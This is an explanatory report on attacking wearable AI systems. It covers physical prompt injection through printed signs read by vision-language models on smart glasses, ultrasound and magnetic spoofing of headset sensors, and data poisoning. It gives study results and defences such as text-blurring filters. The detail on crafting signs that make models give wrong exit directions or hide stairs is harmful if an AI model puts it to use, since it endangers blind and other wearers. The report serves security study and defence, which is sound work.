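# Adversarial manipulation and data poisoning of the sensor feeds of wearable AI systems

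## How wearable AI turns sensor data into advice, and where an attacker can interfere

A wearable AI system is a body-worn device, together with its phone and cloud services, that uses artificial intelligence to interpret sensor data and advise the wearer. Smart glasses, the most familiar kind, look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, microphones, small speakers and, in some models, a display in the lens. Augmented-reality headsets are bulkier. They track the wearer's movement through a room and overlay virtual text, arrows or objects on the wearer's view of it. Both depend on accurate sensor data, so an attacker who makes a camera or motion sensor produce false readings, or corrupts the stored data the AI relies on, can change what the wearer sees or hears and therefore what the wearer does.

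These devices reached a mass market only recently. EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian maker of Ray-Ban eyewear, builds smart glasses with Meta. Its *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) reported sales of two million Ray-Ban Meta glasses since their launch in 2023. Its *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reported more than seven million AI glasses sold in 2025 alone, including other brands. Revenue from the glasses almost doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026). Growth then slowed to 20% in the third quarter, according to Smirnova in *EssilorLuxottica bat les attentes au T3 malgré un ralentissement des lunettes connectées*. Google plans to launch glasses built on its Gemini model by the end of 2026, according to Lo Nostro in *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*.

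The glasses have also gained features. Meta Ray-Ban Display, on sale since September 2025, can show step-by-step instructions in the lens, according to EssilorLuxottica (2025). Meta (2026) announced in June that its glasses without a display would get turn-by-turn walking directions, which they can only give aloud.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a wearer stops at a sign in Italian and asks their smart glasses to translate it into English. A low-power chip in the frame listens for the wake phrase while the main processor sleeps. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in several recent products. The glasses then take a photo. In Meta's design, the phone app links the glasses to the company's servers, according to ZenML, a software company that has summarised the design. Meta's help page explains that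 the photo goes to the company's cloud for processing and the answer comes back as audio. The wearer can later look up the request, image and response in the phone app.

The model in the cloud is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the usual design, the VLM cuts the picture into small patches, converts the patches and the words of the question into lists of numbers, and processes them all as one sequence. It produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time. Developers often add standing instructions, called the system prompt, to the wearer's query, according to *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025), a security study of headsets and glasses that use language models. The developer's instructions, the wearer's question and any words printed in the scene therefore all end up in the same input. Models are trained to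 prioritize the developer's text, but nothing inside the model strictly enforces that priority.

Some models accept still more types of input, such as AnyMAL, a research model that can reason over text, audio, video and motion-sensor data (Meta, 2025). Each added input gives the model more context, but it also gives an attacker another source of data to manipulate.

Speakers in the frame play the answer aloud. Meta's *Generative AI System Card* warns that the output may vary even when the inputs stay the same. This is one reason researchers test an attack on a VLM over many trials. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that produce the attacker's intended output. An attack that succeeds in 30 of 50 trials has an ASR of 60%. The number depends heavily on what the researchers count as a trial (a new photograph, or the same photograph submitted again) and on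 how strictly they define success, so ASRs from different papers are rarely directly comparable. ASR also measures only the machine's output, so finding out whether a wearer would believe that output requires tests with people.

Some requests are processed on the device instead of in the cloud. Meta's live translation runs on the glasses and works without a connection, according to company staff in Meta's *Speaking Our Languages*, so an attacker has no server link to target. The same staff say that on-device processing gives them fewer logs than they would like, which would presumably also make tampering harder to reconstruct.

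Systems also differ in who starts the exchange. Zhang and colleagues call a system reactive if it queries the model when the wearer asks, and proactive if it queries the model in the background, at intervals or whenever a new object comes into view. Their table of published systems lists 17 reactive and seven proactive ones. Meta's live AI falls somewhere between the two. The wearer starts a session, and the camera and microphone then stay active until it ends, according to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*. At launch, Meta said the AI would eventually "give useful suggestions before you even ask", as MacRumors' *Meta's Smart Glasses Gain Live AI and Live Translation* (2024) reported.

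An attacker faces different timing problems with the two designs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a proactive system queries its model more often, which creates more opportunities, but that an outsider can hardly know when those queries happen. A reactive system offers fewer opportunities but clearer cues, such as a spoken wake phrase or an event that other software on the device can observe. Wearers who ask a question also have at least some idea of what a sensible answer would be, context they lack when a warning arrives unprompted.

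### From movement to a drawn arrow

A headset that draws a navigation arrow on the floor has a harder job than glasses that describe a photo, because it must know its pose, meaning its position and orientation in space. Pose consists of six quantities, three for position and three for rotation. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* (Cayir, Acar and colleagues, 2024), a review of headset security, lists the sensors used to track pose, including outward-facing cameras and the accelerometers and gyroscopes that together form the inertial measurement unit (IMU). Depth sensors measure the distance to nearby surfaces and let the headset build a three-dimensional map of the room.

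None of these sensors is enough on its own. The IMU responds very quickly, but it measures acceleration and rotation rate, so the headset has to add up the readings over time to get a position, and small errors add up too. A constant error *b* in acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so an error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by 2.5 centimetres after one second and 2.5 metres after ten. Cameras can stop this drift by recognising fixed features, such as the corner of a door frame, but they are slower and work poorly with blur, darkness and blank walls.

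The headset therefore runs a procedure called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which estimates the pose while building a map of the surroundings. The two tasks depend on each other because the software needs the headset's pose to place features on the map and needs those features to estimate the pose. In a typical loop, the software uses the IMU to predict the headset's new pose, then calculates where mapped features should appear in the next camera frame. It compares that prediction with the actual frame. The difference between a sensor's measurement and the system's prediction is called the residual. The software adjusts its estimate of the pose, and the map if necessary, to make the residuals small, adds any new features to the map, and repeats the loop.

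Combining several sensors into one estimate, with each weighted by its expected error, is sensor fusion. In the simplest case, with two independent estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same distance and expected errors σ₁ and σ₂, the fused value is

(*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If the cameras place a wall at 2.00 metres with an expected error of 1 centimetre, and the IMU-based prediction places it at 2.10 metres with an expected error of 3 centimetres, the cameras get nine times the weight and the fused result is 2.01 metres. This works well for ordinary noise, but the weights reflect only accidental error. An attacker who shifts the cameras' figure by 10 centimetres moves the fused result by 9 centimetres, while the same shift in the IMU's figure moves it by 1 centimetre. Unless the system also checks for implausible residuals, corrupting the sensor with the lowest expected error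 does the most damage.

The arrow has a fixed position in the map. As the wearer's head moves, the headset repeatedly uses the pose to calculate where that position falls in the wearer's view, and draws the arrow there. A two-degree rotation error in the pose shifts an arrow 5 metres away by about 17 centimetres and an arrow 20 metres away by about 70 centimetres, which may be enough to point at the wrong door.

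Few smart glasses estimate their pose yet. Yuan and colleagues list twelve products in a table and mark only three as having spatial awareness. Attacks on the pose estimate therefore apply to headsets and a few advanced glasses, while attacks on the camera input apply to nearly all smart glasses.

### Five places to interfere

Roesner, Kohno and Molnar described the problem in *Augmented Reality* (2011), well before the products existed. In their scenario, a traveller named Alice relies on a head-worn translator. Text in a bus advertisement exploits a bug in her text-recognition software and gives an attacker control. The attacker then overlays false street signs on the real ones and leads her into a dangerous neighbourhood. They called this a deception attack. A security workshop rejected the manuscript, but a much revised version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2014, and Roesner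 and Kohno published the original in 2021. The attack they described required a bug, but a VLM reads text and responds to it by design, so a sign can mislead it even without one.

The scene in front of the wearer is the most accessible place to interfere. The attacker changes the scene, and the camera records it accurately. Roesner and colleagues gave the example of a sandwich shop that puts a small sign in its window that looks to a camera just like a better shop's sign, so the system directs the wearer to the wrong shop. Physical prompt injection also changes the scene, by adding text meant to make a VLM treat it as an instruction or as trusted fact. Roesner and colleagues also explained that tamper-proof sensors would not solve this problem, because the sensors are working properly when they record a manipulated scene.

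An attacker can instead leave the scene alone and spoof the sensor, which means making it report something false by acting on it physically, for example with light, sound or radio. A person standing next to the wearer might see nothing unusual. The false signal enters where the device converts a physical quantity into a number, so the software downstream receives a reading that looks like any other. Spoofing generally takes equipment, which has to be within range.

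Wearable systems rely partly on data from other people. Headsets that show several users the same virtual objects need a common map, and navigation and review services pool observations from many devices. Roesner and colleagues described a restaurant owner who pays people to stand in his restaurant because a review site measures popularity by the number of phones present. Each location reading is true and would pass any check on its own, but the total is misleading. In another scenario, a rival has her associates supply a user's crowdsourced translations.

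An attacker could also interfere through training data, though this route is slower. A model learns from stored examples, so someone who can insert or alter examples may change what it learns. In the worst case, they could train in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Meta can use images that wearers of its glasses use with Meta AI to improve its AI, as MacRumors (2025) reported, and in a question-and-answer sheet for shop staff Meta gives 27 May 2026 as the date from which this applies to interactions in the EU. Contractors also label some of the footage, according to BGR's *New Investigation Reveals Smart Glasses Are Recording Your Most Private Moments*. Images captured in the street can therefore reach the training set, but this does not establish that an outsider could get enough material into it to alter a model.

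Finally, an attacker can interfere with the software on the device or the link that carries its data. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a useful-looking software library that developers then build into their headset apps. The library can alter the virtual scene around a query to the model or append text to the prompt, but it cannot cancel the query once the app has sent it. A code-execution flaw in Ray-Ban Meta glasses would likewise let an attacker run their own program on the device. Cayir and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers attacked the link, crashing the server of a virtual-reality environment by tampering with, duplicating and dropping network packets.

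### Spoofing and poisoning

People often use the phrase "poisoned feed" loosely for both sensor spoofing and data poisoning, which need different remedies. Spoofing manipulates a sensor's readings only while its source, such as a light or sound, is active. Removing the source restores the readings, except for any the system has already saved. Data poisoning corrupts stored data that a system will later rely on, such as a training set or a shared map. Its effects persist after the attacker leaves and can reach wearers who were never near the attacker. Ending it requires finding and deleting the bad records and, in the case of a model, perhaps retraining it.

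A printed sign is hard to classify because it may hang in place for months. It still counts as manipulation of the scene, because it corrupts no stored data and removing it ends the attack.

Spoofing can also turn into poisoning. If someone deceives a headset's sensors while it is building a map, and the headset then saves and shares that map, a few seconds of false readings become a lasting error. Records of conversations could be poisoned in a similar way. Live AI can refer back to earlier parts of a session, and Yuan and colleagues expect future glasses to keep long-term records of a wearer's history and preferences. A false reading stored in these records might affect much later answers, though this is an inference from the design that these sources did not test.

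### What changes when the device is on the body

Phones and cars face many of the same attacks, but a phone user usually looks at the screen and the scene together and has time to compare them. Meta's *Discover the world with multimodal AI glasses* instead promotes the glasses with a walker who hears about a landmark through the speakers while watching the traffic. A wearer told to turn left acts on the instruction within a second or two. The photo that led to it is in the phone app, but hardly anyone will stop on a pavement to check it.

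Some wearers cannot check what the AI tells them. Meta partners with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind and low-vision people with volunteers and companies through live video and AI. The spoken description may be a blind wearer's only account of the scene, which leaves them no way to tell if it is false. A sighted person wearing audio-only glasses can still compare the description with what they see. A display in the lens reduces that protection, because a convincing overlay can cover the object that would have exposed the error.

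Battery capacity limits how thoroughly smart glasses can check their sensor data. Most commercial glasses run on batteries of 200 to 300 milliampere-hours, which Yuan and colleagues put at less than a twentieth of a typical smartphone's capacity. Continuous live AI may drain recent Ray-Ban and Oakley models in about an hour, according to Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks*. A car can carry overlapping sensors and a large computer to compare them. On glasses, every additional sensor or continuous check shortens battery life by minutes, and moving the check to the cloud adds delay.

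Unlike a car passenger, the wearer can defend against an attack by taking the device off. Roesner and colleagues suggested building on this with a reserved command that reliably switches the system off, like Ctrl-Alt-Del on Windows, or a region of the display that always shows the real world. Both ideas depend on the wearer suspecting that something is wrong.

They also assume that the wearer is the one who acts, which is starting to change. In September 2026 Meta announced that Muse, an AI agent that can send email, fill out forms and make purchases, would come to its glasses (The Indian Express, *Meta Connect 2026*, 2026). According to Shivam's *Beyond phones* (2026), the cameras can give the agent visual context. If the agent buys a product it has identified through the camera, a false image could lead to a payment that the wearer has not reviewed, depending on how much confirmation Meta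 requires.

A limited search of public reports found no documented attack of these kinds on a wearer outside research. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on systems that anyone can obtain, including the Meta Quest 3, Ray-Ban Meta glasses and Microsoft's HoloLens 2, but only as proofs of concept. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a wearer who gets a wrong answer will usually blame the AI, which makes many mistakes even when no one is attacking it.

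## Printed text that smart glasses read as an instruction

An attacker can carry out physical prompt injection by leaving a message on a sheet of paper where the glasses' camera will capture it, then waiting for a wearer to ask a question nearby.

Head-worn cameras had a simpler version of this weakness before VLMs existed. In 2013, Google Glass acted automatically on QR codes in its wearer's photographs, so a printed code could trigger an action the wearer had not requested. A manufacturer can fix such a flaw by making the device wait for approval before acting on a code. Ordinary writing is harder to handle because glasses must read it to translate a menu or find the right platform at a station, whereas they lose little by ignoring QR codes.

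In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) photographed printed text with Meta smart glasses and gave the photographs to 12 VLMs. Some models gave the attacker's answer every time in some scenarios, while others never did.

### Why a model confuses a sign with a request

A VLM takes in the photograph and the question together, so a sign in the photograph can influence the answer. The sign sometimes outweighs what the picture plainly shows, partly because of the vision encoder, the component that turns image patches into numbers. Many VLMs use encoders trained by a method called CLIP, which teaches a model to match images with their captions. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading those words is a shortcut to the right match. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the confusion to parts of the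 encoder that carry a disproportionate share of the information about written words. Adjusting those parts made several models more accurate on images with misleading text, without retraining.

Developers train models to follow instructions almost entirely with typed text, according to *Render Before Reading* (2026), so models should be much less inclined to obey a command in an image than a typed one. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that text in an image often fails to override an explicit request from the user. Models are still somewhat inclined to obey commands in images.

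A sign can also mislead without giving an order, by making a false claim, such as that the floor ahead is level. A model that ignored every order in an image would still be exposed to false claims, because wearers want it to rely on signs. If a wearer asks where the exit is, the model could base its answer on a genuine exit sign or a forged one, and a single photograph may not show which it is.

### An attacker who knows the place but not the question

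Li and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who has no access to the model's parameters, architecture or training data. The attacker also cannot touch the glasses or hear the wearer's question, but does know the type of location, which narrows down the likely questions. People near a staircase tend to ask whether the way ahead is safe, and people in a corridor with an exit sign tend to ask for the way out.

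The attacker therefore looks for text that works across many plausible questions. For a scene with *n* likely questions, the score of a candidate text *t* is

*R*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*A*(*q*₁, *t*) + … + *A*(*q*ₙ, *t*)],

where *A* is 1 if the model's answer to that question serves the attacker's aim and 0 if it does not. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, write candidates for each scene. They scored the candidates on digital images and printed the ones that did best. Lower-scoring candidates had clearly lower success rates, so the published results describe an attacker who has prepared. That preparation requires a model to practise on, which anyone with a paid account can get.

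The study covers six scenarios. An attacker might stop the glasses from summarising a whiteboard in a meeting, make them use offensive language about a textbook page, make them describe a person unfavourably, or make their summary of a public notice entirely negative. Two scenarios could lead to physical harm.

In one of them, a visually impaired wearer asks which way the exit is, and the attacker has placed text near the real sign that tells the model to give the opposite direction. If the exit is to the left, the attack counts as a success only if the model answers "right" without attributing that answer to the added text. This test is strict, because an answer such as "a notice says the exit is on the right" counts as a failure even though a blind wearer might well turn right on hearing it.

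In the other case, the wearer asks whether it is safe to walk ahead, and text near a staircase leads the model to answer that the way is flat. A cane or guide dog would probably find the steps, so the danger is greatest for a blind wearer who relies on the glasses alone.

### Twelve models and over 200 photographs

The researchers started with 600 digital images, 100 for each scenario, taken from public datasets and web searches. They then printed the texts, placed them in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs while wearing Meta smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 VLMs from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, not to the assistant built into the glasses. GPT-5.2, which had written the candidate texts, also judged whether each answer counted as a success.

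The highest success rate on the digital images was 96%. In both settings the attacks worked best when the model had to make a decision, such as choosing a direction or judging whether a path was safe. Larger models were often more vulnerable, perhaps because they read small or slanted text better. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model resisted the text or that it failed to read it. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) found both in models' written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to reject the planted note explicitly, while GPT-4o tended to overlook it.

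Distance had the largest effect on the ASR in the photographs. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, the ASR was 0.667 at 1 metre, 0.619 at 1.5 metres, 0.500 at 2 metres and 0.286 at 2.5 metres. GPT-4o's ASR fell from 0.262 to zero over the same range, and all 12 models had a lower ASR at 2.5 metres than at 1 metre. The likely cause is the size of the text in the image. At 2.5 metres, each letter has 40% of the height and 16% of the area it has at 1 metre, so a larger poster would presumably work from further away.

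Light and angle had smaller effects. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate was 0.554 in bright light and 0.482 in dim light. It was 0.612 from the front and 0.518 from 45 degrees to the side. With one model, either gap could be chance, but the rate was lower in dim light for nine of the 12 models and lower from the side for 11. The researchers also report that text near the top of the view generally worked better. The evidence is weak because nearly all the placement rates are multiples of 1/14, which suggests only 14 images per position.

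### How much the numbers can bear

Li and colleagues' abstract gives a maximum real-world success rate of 60%, which understates the worst case. Their results for individual scenarios include five rates of 1.000, three of them for attacks that made Qwen3-VL-235B refuse to describe the scene, give the wrong exit direction or miss the stairs. Both figures can be right if the 60% is an average over scenarios. Qwen3-VL-235B's rates at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres average 0.595, but the researchers do not explain how they calculated the 60%.

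The perfect scores rest on few photographs. Almost every rate in the scenario results is a multiple of 1/26 (0.038, 0.076, 0.115 and so on), which suggests 26 images per scenario. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 26 successes in a row is *p*²⁶. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

*p* = 0.025^(1/26) ≈ 0.87.

A result of 26 out of 26 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% to 100%, and 0 out of 26 is compatible with anything up to 13%. A third of the results are zeros, including the exit scenario for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but these do not establish that the models are immune. If one in ten wearers were sent the wrong way, 26 trials would include no such cases about 6% of the time.

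The evidence for the distance effect is stronger. Those rates are consistent with about 42 images at each distance, with 28 successes at 1 metre and 12 at 2.5 metres. The 95% intervals, roughly 52–79% and 17–44%, do not overlap. All these intervals are calculated as if the photographs were independent. Several photographs of one sign in one corridor are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

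The results also don't include an error rate for the same scenes without the planted text. VLMs make mistakes about directions and steps even without an attack, and some of those mistakes would count as successful attacks. Such mistakes are very unlikely to explain a success rate of 1.000, but they could account for part of the lower rates.

### Text that people overlook

A wearer who notices a strange sign may distrust the answer, so the researchers also tried texts in Chinese and German, and texts in fluorescent ink that appear only under ultraviolet light. They report that models could still read both kinds in the glasses' photographs, but their main results don't include a separate success rate for either. Fluorescent ink lets the attacker control when the text appears, but it turns ultraviolet light into visible light, so a person looking at that moment would see the text too.

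An attack can be much weaker when its text is in a language other than English. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same attack in four languages. The success rate fell from 95% in English to 88% in Chinese with GPT-4o, from 98% to 19% with GPT-4 Turbo, and from 92% to 12% with a large Llama 3.2 model.

Very small print is also a poor way to hide a message. Kwon (2026), in *SEOYUN*, calculated that at a reading distance of 35 centimetres the human eye can resolve details of about 0.10 millimetres. A camera with a 100-degree field of view and 4,032 pixels across records one pixel for every 0.21 millimetres, or one for every 0.54 millimetres if the software reduces the image to 1,536 pixels across. Under those assumptions, the person sees finer detail than the camera. People can still miss legible text, because they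 walk past dozens of signs without reading them.

Kwon proposes printing notices on exam papers that would make a VLM refuse to help candidates cheat with AI glasses, as some in Korea have reportedly tried to do. Kwon gives no measurements for the proposal. It also depends on a weakness that developers are trying to remove, because a model that ignored planted instructions would ignore the exam notice too.

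### Tests on the glasses' own assistant

Zhang and colleagues tested the complete product by questioning Meta AI on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They put a sticker on a packet of biscuits and asked how many calories it contained. In the pair of answers they published, the assistant gave about 170 calories for one brand and then, misled by the sticker, about 200 for another.

In another test, the wearer asked the assistant to describe a computer screen. One message on the screen made it decline and say "hello", and another made it decline and announce a discount at a cosmetics chain. The same screen image produced the advertisement on a Meta Quest 3 headset that used GPT-4o, so the weakness was not specific to Meta's model.

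The researchers write that these example attacks generally succeeded, but they don't report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The tests do show that planted text can get all the way from the glasses' camera through Meta's servers to the speaker, which the experiments on separate models cannot show.

Zhang and colleagues also tested scenes with ordinary hazards and no planted text. When asked how to clean the things in a sink, the assistant gave washing-up instructions without mentioning the mobile phone among the dishes. When asked how long to microwave some food, it suggested one to two minutes, overlooking a metal spoon and the fact that the bowl contained no food. These omissions look the same as those an attack would cause by suppressing a warning.

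### Robots, rooms and newer models

Other groups have tested physical injection with different cameras and looser definitions of success. Ling and colleagues tested ten models in simulated streets and homes, and six of them on a small ground vehicle with cameras. On the vehicle, success rates ranged from 80% to 98%, far above most of the results from the Meta glasses, for at least two reasons. An attack counted as a success if the target word appeared anywhere in the output, and the vehicle's navigation task accepted only six actions, such as stopping or turning left. Getting a model to output "stop" is easier than getting it to report that an existing staircase isn't there. In a small preliminary test, the group also found that models followed a sign more readily when it seemed to address them specifically, and the group used this finding in the attack.

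Ling and colleagues also found that the attack worked less often at greater distances, as it did with the glasses. On the vehicle, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at 1 metre to 36% at 5 metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the rates for the six models were between 3% and 31%, so the attack is not robust at steep angles, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to viewing angle.

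Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, studied where in a three-dimensional space an attacker should place an object bearing text, such as a whiteboard, to make a model describe the surroundings as somewhere else, for example a suburban street as a library. In real offices, homes and streets, the attack succeeded 52.3% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55.8% against GPT-4o-mini. These rates come from 216 frames, most of which the researchers produced by blurring, cropping or otherwise altering their photographs. If each photograph yielded five altered copies, there were only 36 originals. *Devil in the Lens* also tested GPT-4o-mini, but its attack succeeded only 11.9% of the time at 1 metre. An attack's success rate evidently depends as much on the task and the wording as on the model.

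Robots face the same problem, and they act without a person in between. A group led from UC Santa Cruz developed CHAI, a set of attacks that optimise both a sign's wording and its appearance. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials on object-tracking drones, 81.8% on driving decisions and 68.1% on drone landings, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. The drone tests ran in simulators, and the driving tests used photographs of real roads. Printed signs also misled a small robot car in a university corridor.

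Samarakoon and colleagues used plain printed notes to attack models that planned how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The 5,670 trials used only 63 different photographs, because the researchers repeated each test ten times for each command. Giving the robot a full sorting rule instead of a short command made the attacks succeed more often, raising the rate for Gemini from 21.3% to 41.2%. A more detailed request from the wearer may therefore not protect against such notes.

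These models are all older than those of autumn 2026, so the rates may not hold for the systems that glasses use now. In a September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in software agents, using digital images meant to obtain private information or trigger a specific command. Existing ways of writing instructions into an image succeeded at most 18% of the time, while an adaptive attack, which revises the text in response to the model's answers, succeeded at least 47% of the time. Newer models thus seem to resist crude attacks better but to remain vulnerable to persistent ones. An attacker cannot revise a printed sign after each passer-by, but they can test and revise the text beforehand on their own glasses.

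### Filtering text before the model reads it

Programmers have long defended software with input validation, checking data before a program acts on it. The simplest equivalent for a VLM is to tell it to ignore instructions in images, but the results vary widely. Samarakoon and colleagues found this 75–100% effective, depending on the model. Li and Chen found that it reduced their attack's success rate from 63–65% to 43–49% in the same virtual scenes.

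They also asked a model to output a code word whenever an image contained instructions. The model raised false alarms on 13.9% of clean frames and missed every frame that contained injected text. The injected text reached the same model that was supposed to detect it, and apparently overrode the check.

Li and colleagues put the check outside the VLM. Their filter, TaCo-Guard, works in four steps:

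1. Text-recognition software finds the written text in the photograph.
2. A separate language model gives each piece of text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction.
3. The filter blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.
4. The VLM receives the altered photograph along with the wearer's question.

The filter needs no access to the VLM's internals, so a manufacturer could place it in front of a commercial model. The table gives success rates, before and after filtering, for half of the models and the three decision scenarios.

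| Model | Refuses to describe scene | Wrong exit direction | Hidden stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.000 → 0.153 | 1.000 → 0.115 | 1.000 → 0.153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.000 → 0.038 | 0.230 → 0.000 | 0.884 → 0.076 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.038 → 0.000 | 0.538 → 0.076 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.346 → 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.615 → 0.115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 → 0.115 | 0.000 | 0.615 → 0.230 |
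| Llama 4 Scout | 0.423 → 0.076 | 0.307 → 0.038 | 0.692 → 0.115 |

The drops are large, and most are too large to be chance, but the remaining rates are still serious for a safety warning. A rate of 0.153 is 4 out of 26, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 35%.

With the filter on, Claude Sonnet 4 still failed on 6 of the 26 stairs photographs, while Qwen3-VL-235B, which had failed on all 26 without it, failed on only 4. This difference is puzzling because the filter blurs the same text for both models. Claude may have been more sensitive to text the filter missed, or it may have overlooked the stairs in some photographs for reasons unrelated to the text. A test on clean photographs would have shown whether it did.

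The group's second defence works inside the vision encoder. It compares the numbers that represent each part of the original photograph with those for the version that TaCo-Guard has blurred. Planted text should make some of these numbers differ sharply, or "drift". The defence moves those back towards the blurred version:

*z*′ = (1 − α)*z* + α*z*₀,

where *z* comes from the original photograph, *z*₀ from the blurred one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to correct. This suppresses suspicious text without removing it completely.

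The evidence for this method is slight. The researchers tested it on two models in the exit scenario. The rate fell from 0.346 to 0.076 for Llama 3.2 11B and from 0.038 to zero for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the drop amounts to a single photograph. TaCo-Guard alone produced identical results, so there is no reason here to prefer the more complicated method. The method also can't correct for text that TaCo-Guard fails to blur, because both versions then contain the text and there is no drift between them.

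### What blurring costs, and who might get around it

A genuine warning can look much like an attack. "Do not enter" and "Use other exit" are short commands that contradict what the wearer was about to do, and planted instructions often have the same form. If the filter blurs a real warning, a blind wearer may never learn about it.

Li and colleagues write that the filter has a limited effect on normal use because it masks selectively, but they report no measurement of this effect. Such omissions are common. *MPIDetector* (2026) points out that benchmarks for detecting prompt injection usually contain no harmless queries, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

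Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose the glasses photograph 10,000 pieces of text and one is malicious. A filter that wrongly blurs 1% of harmless text would hide about 100 harmless pieces to stop, at best, one attack. Most of those 100 would be trivial, but the filter can't separate out the ones the wearer needed.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) measured this kind of harm. Its defence replaces suspicious text with two different, irrelevant texts in turn and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. It achieved a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% on attacked images and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%. The defence suits questions that the rest of the picture can answer, such as what an object is. It seems less suited to a question about the way out, because the answer is on the sign and replacing the sign's words would remove it.

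Ling and colleagues found that masking all text in the image gave the strongest protection but also removed the signs that people need in public places. Masking only text with certain keywords kept more useful signs but stopped fewer attacks, because the attack did not depend on those keywords. Samarakoon and colleagues found masking 100% effective for their robot, whose sorting task required no reading, but warned that it could impair tasks that require reading. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, add that models' weaknesses differ so much that no single defence will suit them all.

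None of the published TaCo-Guard results involve an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the filter and designs the text to pass it. Li and colleagues chose texts for their effect on VLMs and did not have to keep the score below 0.7. An adaptive attacker could try a calm false statement instead of a command, since the filter looks for instructions. They could also test texts on the filter beforehand, because the language model that does the scoring is freely available. The 85–90% reductions for Qwen3-VL-235B were therefore measured against attackers who did not know about the filter.

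Another option is to keep the text and tell the wearer where the answer came from. When attacks on the robot planner succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned the planted note 99.9% of the time, so the system usually had the information it needed to attribute the answer. Glasses could say "a paper notice says the floor is level" instead of "the floor is level". A blind wearer who heard the longer version would at least have a reason to check with a cane or ask someone nearby.

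## Light and other signals that deceive cameras, depth sensors and microphones

An attacker can spoof a sensor with a signal it is built to detect, such as light aimed at a camera, or with one its electronics were not designed to pick up, such as a radio wave that induces a voltage in a cable.

Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on cameras, depth sensors and microphones in cars, robots and smart speakers, or on bare sensors in a laboratory. In *False Reality*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked virtual-reality headsets and measured how people reacted. Their study is the closest evidence of what a wearer would experience, but the attacks they measured acted on motion and magnetic sensors, and they mention only a preliminary test on infrared cameras.

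### What happened to people in headsets

Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the headset or change its software, but knows its model and can practise on an identical one. They tested five devices: two Meta Quest 2 headsets with different software versions, a Meta Quest 3, a PICO 4 Pro and Google Cardboard (a simple viewer that holds a phone).

In the first attack, ultrasound disturbed the headset's motion sensors, so the virtual room drifted relative to the real one. In the second, ultrasound directed at a hand controller displaced the wearer's virtual hand. In the third, a magnetic field distorted the reading of a Hall sensor, a magnetic-field detector that measures the distance between the headset's two displays. The headset then shifted its images as though the displays had moved, which made the picture shake.

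The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials on each device.

| Device | Headset position | Virtual hand | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest 2 (v60) | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Meta Quest 2 (v50) | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| PICO 4 Pro | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Meta Quest 3 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Google Cardboard | – | – | 20 |

The average success rates are 85%, 87.5% and 98%, but the test conditions favoured the attack. The researchers tuned the signal to each device and put the headsets on a mannequin, which keeps still. They counted any disturbance of the function as a success. Cardboard has no motor for adjusting its displays, so the signal presumably interfered with a sensor in the phone.

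The user tests had 20 participants aged 18 to 35, who did not know that the study was about security. In the walking test, they had to walk quickly to a virtual target 2.25 metres away, near the edge of the area the headset treated as safe. Over 15 trials, they went an average of 0.597 metres too far.

This overshoot is consistent with the drift in the headset's estimated position, which the sound moved backwards at roughly 0.25 metres per second. A wearer walking at 1.35 metres per second would therefore seem to move at 1.10 metres per second, take 2.05 seconds to reach the target, and walk 2.76 metres, about half a metre too far. The headset could not warn the wearer because it used the same false position to place the safety boundary. The position error remained after the sound stopped, so the attacker didn't have to keep the speaker aimed at the wearer.

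In the controller test, volunteers steered a robot arm by moving their own arm. The robot arm went off course in all 15 trials, by an average of 0.626 metres.

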